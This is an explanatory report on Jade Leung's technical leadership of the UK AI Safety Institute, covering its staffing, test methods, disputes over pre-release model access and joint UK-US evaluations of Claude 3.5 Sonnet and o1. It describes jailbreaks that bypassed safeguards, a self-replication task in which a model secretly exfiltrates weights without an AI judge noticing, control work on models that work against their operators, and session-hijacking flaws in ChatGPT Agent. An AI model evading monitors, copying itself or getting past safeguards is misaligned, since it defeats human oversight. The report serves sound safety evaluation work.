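# Jade Leung's technical leadership of the UK AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025

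## Jade Leung's post and the building of the research teams

Jade Leung is a specialist in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and company practices can steer the development of artificial intelligence. Until the end of September 2026 she was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Before that she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where she was head of research and partnerships, and then became governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. When the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recruited her, it described her work at OpenAI as covering regulation of the most capable models, international governance, and safety protocols for future models.

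The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its protections hold, and research ways to make models safer. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

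The AI Safety Institute began as a task force, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By then the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Sunak early access to their models for testing. It took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and testing, while the Taskforce's other duties, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the technology department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies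 and researchers. It also specifies that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for any decision to release a model.

### Leung's posts

Leung joined the Taskforce in October 2023, a few weeks before it became the institute. Accounts differ on when she became chief technology officer. Perrigo (2024), in the TIME profile *Jade Leung*, dated the title to her arrival. The institute did not announce the appointment until May 2024, in its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024). Hogarth (2024) gave her no title when he praised her work in *AI Safety Institute* in February 2024. The institute's date is safer to use.

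Perrigo wrote in September 2024 that Leung's two main tasks were to staff a new organisation and to design and oversee the evaluations that check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

From August 2025 she did the job part-time. The government appointed her the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting to Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, and she split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office credited her with a leading role in establishing the institute and with "helping build its technical research capability". The AI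 minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further in the same announcement and thanked her for building the institute. The Cabinet Office's more limited credit fits the record better, as farewell notices are usually generous.

### The case for a public body

Leung has publicly argued for the institute on grounds of legitimacy. She told Perrigo that decisions about AI belong with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", and that this body must be outside the companies that build the models. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), she added that only governments can really claim the right to make those decisions.

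In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the transcript of a 2018 talk, Leung (2019) argued that states were ill-equipped to lead in the early stages and that private laboratories were better placed. She said that laws treat a technology as fixed while it keeps changing, and that a state's authority stops at its borders while the companies work worldwide. She also said that governments lacked the in-house expertise to judge an uncertain technology, so they would either clamp down out of fear or act too late. She still accepted that states were the only legitimate political authorities, and that companies could not pass laws or be trusted to monitor their own compliance. Her earlier position is therefore closer to her later work at the institute than it looks. Much of the difference is over whether a government can acquire the expertise, and the institute was an attempt to acquire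 it.

Many in the industry doubted that the government had the expertise to deal with AI. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) quoted the remark in its first progress report as a claim it had to disprove. Its second report, in October, called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge and conceded that it could not match the companies' pay. Leung took a large pay cut. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

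Recruitment still went well, so the argument from pay has turned out weaker than it sounded, but the argument from knowledge has held up better. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in January 2025 that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out every risk and that some experiments could be done only inside the companies. The New York Times reported that in May 2026 the institute's researchers still received no information about how the leading models are trained. Leung told the newspaper that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night, one of the reasons she had given in 2018 for letting companies lead.

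The institute also differs from the public body Leung speaks of, which makes decisions about AI. The institute makes none of the most important decisions itself. It supplies evidence, and ministers and companies decide what to do with it.

### Staff, money and leadership

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the years that team members had spent in frontier AI research. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October, when Leung joined, then grew more slowly to 168 in January 2024. The measure is odd because one veteran counts for as much as several able newcomers. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, when Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the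 year. It had over 30 that May. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute put its technical staff at more than 100, in addition to its policy and operations teams. The exact figure is uncertain, because The New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026.

The Taskforce started with £100 million, and in November 2023 the government promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the need remained. The institute's budget is now £66 million a year. The New York Times put the 2026 funding of its American counterpart at about $10 million.

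Leung was one of several people in charge, some of whom had joined before her. Hogarth and Rajkumar did the first hiring in the summer of 2023. Oliver Ilott came from the Prime Minister's private office that September as director, to lead the civil servants on whom the researchers depended. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, became the first research director at about the same time and kept his university post. In February 2024 Hogarth announced two more research directors: Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, who took charge of the work on AI's effects on society. David Krueger, who had helped to scope the research programme, returned to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, recruited alongside Leung to work on social harms, left within months.

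The core of the team existed before Leung arrived, and Gal and Irving had the deepest machine-learning experience in the leadership. Leung's earlier posts were all in governance. The sources link her to the team's growth after October 2023 and to the evaluations.

### The kinds of test

The AI Safety Institute (2024) set out four kinds of test in its first account of its methods.

- A question set is an automated exam that gives a quick, shallow reading of what a model knows. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models tested rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
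- In red teaming, experts spend time with a model, probing it for dangerous abilities or for ways around its safeguards, the measures that stop it from answering harmful requests. The question sets help to show them where to dig.
- A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. The people without it can still use existing tools such as web search.
- In an agent task, the model gets tools such as a web browser and has to take a series of steps towards a goal. METR, a research group, told one such agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. It researched the student well and drafted a plausible email, then failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

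In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that no single test is enough. The institute had evaluated 16 models by then, and they insisted that the results were not safety certificates. Tests can reveal dangers, but a model that passes may still have dangers that nobody tested for.

### From the first test areas to the 2025 agenda

The institute's first programme, in February 2024, covered misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and societal impacts. The misuse work covered chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The work on autonomous systems covered agents that might copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable AI. The work on societal impacts included bias. In one bias test, staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model for career advice. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat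 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended this 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

Work of that sort was dropped from the institute's remit when its name changed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, and in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) he said that the institute's work "won't change". The same press release ruled out any focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth maintained that security had been the focus from the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had asked the institute to look at societal harms and that it had invited grant applications on them. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department would deal with bias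 through other schemes. He also kept in scope the risk that comes from the models themselves when no one is misusing them, which the word "security" might seem to exclude. Kyle's assurance was therefore accurate for most of the staff, with bias research the exception. The main addition was a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, has six risk domains:

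| Domain | What the institute studies |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that helps people attack computer systems |
| Dual-use science | Scientific skill that could also serve to do harm; the institute withholds the details |
| Criminal misuse | Help with crimes such as fraud |
| Autonomous systems | AI that escapes control or does harm without real human oversight |
| Societal resilience | Effects of wide adoption, such as over-reliance on AI or unstable markets |
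| Human influence | Manipulation, persuasion and emotional dependence |

Societal impacts had in effect become two domains, which still included persuasion but no longer included bias. The cyber team was the furthest along, with more than 80 automated evaluations. It also had specialists work directly with the models, because automated tests often failed to show the most a model could do when a skilled person used it.

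Two further programmes deal with measurement. The science of evaluations team checks the institute's own claims and works out what conclusions a small number of test runs can support. The capabilities post-training team improves the prompts, tools and extra training given to a model for a test, because a poorly equipped model scores low and can wrongly appear safe.

The autonomous systems team turns the broad worry that an AI system could copy itself across the internet on its own into something it can measure. If the team used a single pass-or-fail test, every model would fail until one passed, perhaps without warning. The team therefore begins by mapping how control might fail, using methods from nuclear safety and aviation such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. The team then divides the dangerous ability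 into the sub-capabilities it requires, and divides those in turn. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of one-way arrows that never loop back, in which one basic skill can contribute to several larger ones.

The team then builds tasks, many of them set among mock websites and networks. It built 50 for self-replication. In one, a model has to do a legitimate job while secretly copying out another model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it. The attempt succeeds only if a language model acting as judge detects nothing. The results show the team which of the abilities needed for self-replication a new model already has, well before any model has them all. But the method depends on the team having identified the right abilities, and a model that passes each task separately may still fail to combine them.

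The agenda also gives much more room to mitigation. Evaluation had dominated the institute's first year, but the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that models were gaining abilities faster than anyone was learning to contain them. Three teams work on mitigation. The safeguards analysis team attacks the protections on existing models and looks for better defences. Its methods include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators, and designs monitoring and restrictions that would hold even then. It has sketched how a developer could justify using an agent internally. The developer would need to prove that the red team had drawn out the model's full ability to leak data, that the controls would work as well in real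 use as in testing, and that it had been cautious in extrapolating from the results.

The AI Security Institute's alignment team wants models that do not attempt harm. It is starting with debate, the method Irving was already known for, which trains an AI system in a game of argument where honesty is meant to be the winning strategy. Theoretical work has shown that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. The team, which wrote that no known technical mitigation is reliable beyond human-level AI, plans to split problems like this into parts that computer scientists and mathematicians outside the field can work on, and to fund their work. The institute's Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security.

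## Getting access to AI models before release

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, because no British law requires developers to provide access. The arrangement began with a promise that Rishi Sunak obtained five months before Leung joined. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In June he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

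### What the promise meant

Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but had settled none of the technical details, according to TIME. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. They might have meant the models' weights, copies that the government could run on its own secure computers to test for knowledge of classified subjects such as nuclear weapons, or only a link to a model on the company's machines. Taken literally, the phrase did not require access before release, since a company can give priority access to a model that is already on sale.

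The dispute over model weights began in the weeks after Sunak's speech, before Leung arrived. The government asked for the weights because they allow a much deeper examination than typing questions into a model does. The companies refused because other governments, including undemocratic ones, would then ask too, and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind. They dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it.

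The officials were right about those tests, since question sets and red teaming only require sending a model text and reading its replies. They gave up the chance to look inside a model for behaviour it does not show in conversation. At the start of 2025 the institute lacked both the expertise and the infrastructure to do that. Irving told TIME that the institute would "ask again, more intensely" if it came to need such access.

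Another problem was that a company able to watch the tests on its own servers might adjust its model to pass them without removing the dangerous behaviour. TIME described a compromise in which the companies keep no logs of the institute's tests and do not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers enter no classified information and use harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, a tester asks about a harmless one. Irving argued that a model able to design advanced experiments for the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

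The institute largely has to trust the promise about logs, because the models run on the companies' computers. A stand-in measures a model's skill but doesn't show whether the model has learned a particular secret. Testers could have checked that directly on government hardware.

### Which models the institute tested

The promise grew at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where nine developers agreed to work with governments on testing models for the most extreme risks before release, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The Financial Times first reported this, and *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* added that no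 policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky.

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without first letting the institute test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The MPs on the committee called the report a major concern, if accurate, and asked the government to name any company that had refused and give the company's reasons.

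Anthropic overcame the difficulty quickly. When it launched its next leading model in June, it disclosed that the institute had tested it beforehand. The government does not publish a list of such tests, so the public record comes from companies, journalists and Parliament:

- Gemini Ultra (Google, early 2024). The Financial Times reported that the institute had access to it. TIME confirmed the test a year later through three unnamed people, two of whom said that it had found no significant new risks.
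- Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024). Anthropic disclosed the test in its launch documents.
- The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (late 2024). The institute tested both with its American counterpart.
- Gemini 3 (Google, November 2025). A written question to ministers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned the institute's early access as a fact.
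- Claude Mythos (Anthropic, April 2026). Anthropic kept this model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The question about Gemini 3 also covered whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered in January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has received, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

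The 16 models that Ilott and Leung counted in the institute's first year include models that were already public, which the institute tests regularly to keep track of what AI can do. TIME could establish only that the institute had access to at least three of the 16 before launch. Although the total is good evidence of how much testing the staff could do, it is poor evidence of how far the companies had kept their promise.

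### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had looked like the one reliable partner in April 2024, but a year later it was being criticised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. When Fortune (2025) asked whether it had submitted the model to British or American government testers, Google did not answer. It published a short model card (a developer's description of how it built and tested a model) 22 days after the release. The detailed results it published on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

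In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the letter asked Google to say which government agencies test each model and when. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

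Google's other defence was that the March version was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production version. This defence is weak because Google had already opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the group behind the letter, also describes the "preview" version of 16 April as essentially the same model.

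However, the Seoul commitments are weaker than the letter might suggest. The companies had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by announcing that no government had tested its model. Google therefore failed to meet the Seoul text by staying silent until August. Its late delivery of the model is hard to reconcile with the earlier agreement at Bletchley Park, which was about testing before release.

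### Fitting the tests into the time available

Even when a company cooperates, there may be little time to test a model before launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how staff prepare. They design and review the experiments and draft the results report before they connect to the model. They use code names for each company and exercise to keep news of an unreleased model from spreading. They were also considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one being released, though it was unclear how similar it had to be.

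The tests themselves come in three tiers. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | What the staff do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1: light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| 2: standard | Manual work to draw out the model's best performance, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
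| 3: elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study | Several weeks |

Suppose a company sends the institute a model four weeks before launch. In the first few days, staff run automated tests in chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks, and compare the scores with those of the best earlier models. The chemistry score is much higher, so chemistry goes to the second tier. For the next week or two, staff rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools and read its answers closely. They find that it can diagnose why an experiment failed, which earlier models could not do. That justifies the third tier, in which chemists question the model at length and novices may attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without its help. This third tier takes several weeks, but the launch is now less than three weeks away. The company can wait for the results or release the model without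 them.

Suppose the same model is also unusually good at breaking into computer systems, but handles the institute's standard test software badly. It keeps sending commands in the wrong format, so it scores no higher than its predecessor. This is a false negative, meaning the test misses a real danger. Nothing triggers the second tier, in which someone reading the transcripts would probably have spotted and fixed the formatting problem. The cyber inquiry ends after a few days, and the report records no increase in ability.

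The least accurate tests therefore determine whether a model is examined further. The institute listed low accuracy as a drawback of the first tier, treated the risk of false negatives as an open scientific question, and described the three tiers as a work in progress. Part of the remedy is to give marks for partial success, so that a model that completes half of an attack is rated closer to dangerous than one that cannot start. Another part is to test many kinds of task, because the institute had found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber-security. Putting some models through the second tier even after unremarkable first-tier results would be a more direct check, but it would use up time that the tiers are meant to save.

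### The case against voluntary testing

The companies decide what the institute sees, so it has a strong reason not to upset them. TIME reported that officials concluded from the dispute over weights that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Ministers have a further motive, because they want the companies to invest in Britain. Irving said that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

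The institute's access to models is also limited. In its October 2024 account, it asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch off other safeguards, give the model extra training, and hear what the company's own testers had found. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so testers who receive only the public version have to break its safeguards before they can measure its capabilities. That takes up part of an already short testing period.

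The institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, and The New York Times found in 2026 that it still shared much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Ilott and Leung said this was because the results often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the details of a biological test, but a much weaker one to withhold the names of the models tested, which Anthropic and OpenAI have published themselves. Under the present practice, the public hears about access when a company wants to publicise it and seldom hears about refusals.

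Critics can also charge that the institute lends its authority to the companies. Ilott and Leung insist that the tests are not safety certificates, but this answers only part of the criticism, because the institute cannot control how companies use its name. In a statement in August 2025, Google cited the institute's checks as proof that it had taken care with a model, although the institute had received that model only after its public release.

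The best argument for the voluntary system is that the alternative in 2023 was to rely on the companies' own tests. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs that this worried the government because the companies were rushing to market and would be "marking their own homework". The system has also produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team reports. Voluntary testing works when a company wants to find its model's faults and has time to fix them, but it offers little protection against a company that would rather release the model first.

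### The missing law

Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and Peter Kyle said during the campaign that he would "require" them to share their safety tests. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the new government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, calling it a critical step towards the power and independence the institute needed. In January 2025 ministers welcomed MPs' findings on the need to legislate, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary of the government's response by the law firm Wiggin.

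The plan then stalled, and in February 2025 news reports linked the delay to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A Labour source later told The Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background", a remark repeated in Computing's *Kicking the can*. The statutory footing was still not in place in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over access to models among ten gaps in Britain's defences.

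By then the voluntary system had failed, for reasons mostly unrelated to the companies' goodwill. Google DeepMind had signed a research agreement with the institute in 2025, and the Mythos test in April 2026 had shown how good access could be. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House reversed its request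 after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) suggested was a sign of a softer American position on international safety work.

At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The same day, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. An agreement on that principle would not in itself entitle the institute to see a model.

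A British law would help only to a limited extent, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described as outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company would still face a hard choice if the British government demanded a model and the US government asked it to refuse.

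## Joint tests with the US AI Safety Institute

Most leading developers are American, so the institute's natural partner abroad was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. They also planned at least one joint test, on a model that was already public. Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

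The memorandum did not give either institute access to unreleased models. The British institute relied on its own voluntary arrangements with the companies, and the American one announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release. The US institute also planned to work closely with the British one to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Once both had access, they went further than the memorandum had promised, and conducted the two joint tests they published in 2024 before the models were released to the public.

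The UK and US institutes each ran their own tests on the same model, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. They gave the developer their first findings before the release and later published one report. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Together the institutes tested more than either could have alone, but neither repeated the other's tests, so they had little direct check on either set of results.

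The institutes, not individual researchers, signed the reports, so Leung's part in the tests can be inferred only from her job, which included overseeing the UK evaluations.

### How the tests worked

For many of the tests, staff ran the model as an agent, using software that repeats a short loop. The software sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer before adding the output to the record. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or a set limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber test.

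The cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If the string is on a website with a security flaw, for example, the agent might list the site's pages, notice a login form in the output, and write a short program to probe it. The software marks the task as solved if the agent submits the right string, so no human judge is needed.

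Staff first ran draft tests on a development set, a separate group of practice tasks, to catch formatting errors and other faults that could hide a model's ability. They read the results by hand and corrected the prompts and the virtual computers before running the full tests.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical document on the new model, mentions the joint test, but the institutes published their results only on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The main scores were:

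| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |

The British cyber test had 47 challenges. Staff and outside experts wrote 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. The other 15 came from a public competition. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional security experience. Few challenges were above apprentice level, and none required the skills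 of a state's hackers.

The cyber differences look larger as percentages than as counts, because each was a single task. In the British test, the new model solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), one more than the comparison model (29%). In the American test, it solved 13 of 40 tasks (32.5%), one fewer than the comparison model (35%).

British testers also tried helping the model with tasks it had failed. On one task, the model found every device on a network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with human guidance. This result is more informative than recording only that the model failed, because it shows which step a human accomplice would have had to perform.

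The American test of AI development gave the model nine machine-learning problems, such as training a program to identify marine wildlife in photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting version, and 100% matched the best human result. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the previous Sonnet. The detailed results give the previous Sonnet's score as 46%, while the summary gives 48%. The new model's lead in general reasoning was larger, but the institute compared it in that test only with the previous Sonnet and GPT-4o, not with OpenAI's o1-preview.

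Only the American biology results are public, because the British institute withheld its own from this report and from the later one on o1. The US institute used multiple-choice questions on practical research and compared the model's results with a baseline from experts with doctoral training. The model scored well below the experts on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning how to copy DNA. It did about as well as they did on reading tables and, with software tools, slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences. The questions tested general laboratory skill rather than knowledge of biological weapons, so the published results don't show how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

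The clearest finding was that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks to get the model to comply with most of the harmful requests it tried. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks, and attacks it had developed against the previous Sonnet worked unchanged on the new one. It concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

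### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The company confirmed that both institutes had tested a version of the model beforehand, but left their results out of its safety document. The institutes published the results in a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that covered cyber-attacks, biology and software, but not safeguards.

The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff reworded the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained when they ran the full tests, so they returned to the practice tasks to reduce them and then ran everything again.

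| Test | Run by | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The repairs may not have removed every fault. In one group of British tasks, where the agent has to notice that some of the tools supplied are broken, o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, against 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. Yet o1 had the best scores on questions that required web browsing, at all three levels of difficulty. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version of o1 better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

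In biology, o1 scored below the human experts in four of the five areas and about level with them on reading tables. It also matched them on planning how to copy DNA when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. The US institute then changed some of the sequence questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the answer choices had helped the models somewhat. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 instead of 379.

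Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the models' attempts at the American cyber test and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

### How much the scores can support

The cyber scores in both tables use Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it has not. But it hides unreliability, since one success in ten counts as much as ten in ten. In the American test, o1's lead is 10 points by Pass@10 but about 5 by the average success rate of single attempts.

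The 10-point lead is also uncertain. The scores of 45% and 35% represent 18 and 14 solved tasks out of 40. The institutes gave each score a standard error, which estimates how much the score might have changed with a different selection of tasks. They divided the standard deviation of the results by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. Each task counts as 1 if solved and 0 if not, so o1's standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.50. Dividing that by √39 gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The same calculation for the model on 35% gives 7.6 points. If the two models had faced unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is more than the gap.

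However, both models faced the same tasks. o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved, so it beat the best of them on four tasks and lost to it on none. If the two models were equally good, o1 would win all four with a probability of 1 in 16, so this is weak evidence that o1 was better. Its advantage was also narrow. It was the only model to solve three of the challenges, but all three were in cryptography, and it solved one of them just once in ten attempts.

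Comparing scores between the two reports is riskier still. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% in December, though the model had not changed. The November score covered 14 tasks and the December score 13, which would mean that it solved five the first time and six the second. The o1 report's summary gives o1 46% on these tasks, but its detailed results give 36%, which does not match any whole number of successes out of 13. Either figure could be a mistake, so the claim that o1 equalled Sonnet at this level is unreliable.

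The American scores also changed, with Sonnet's result on improving machine-learning models falling from 57% to 49% after the US institute adjusted the number of attempts and the message limit. In the Sonnet test, staff had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models. This made staff less likely to miss a danger in the new model, but it could have put the other companies' models at a disadvantage.

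The scores probably understate what the models could do. The institutes had limited time, used a simple agent design, and spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost. Real users would have months to find better techniques. The British institute wrote that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. But a capture-the-flag puzzle is tidier than an attack on a real company, and the tasks may not have resembled real work. Both reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or suitable for release.

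The scores are now of historical interest, because in April 2026, 18 months after the Sonnet test, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too good at hacking to release publicly.

### Later joint work and the resulting fixes

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The partnership continued, but its most visible work shifted from scoring new models to finding weaknesses that companies could fix. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's research as done in partnership with the British institute.

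The two institutes worked on different problems at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

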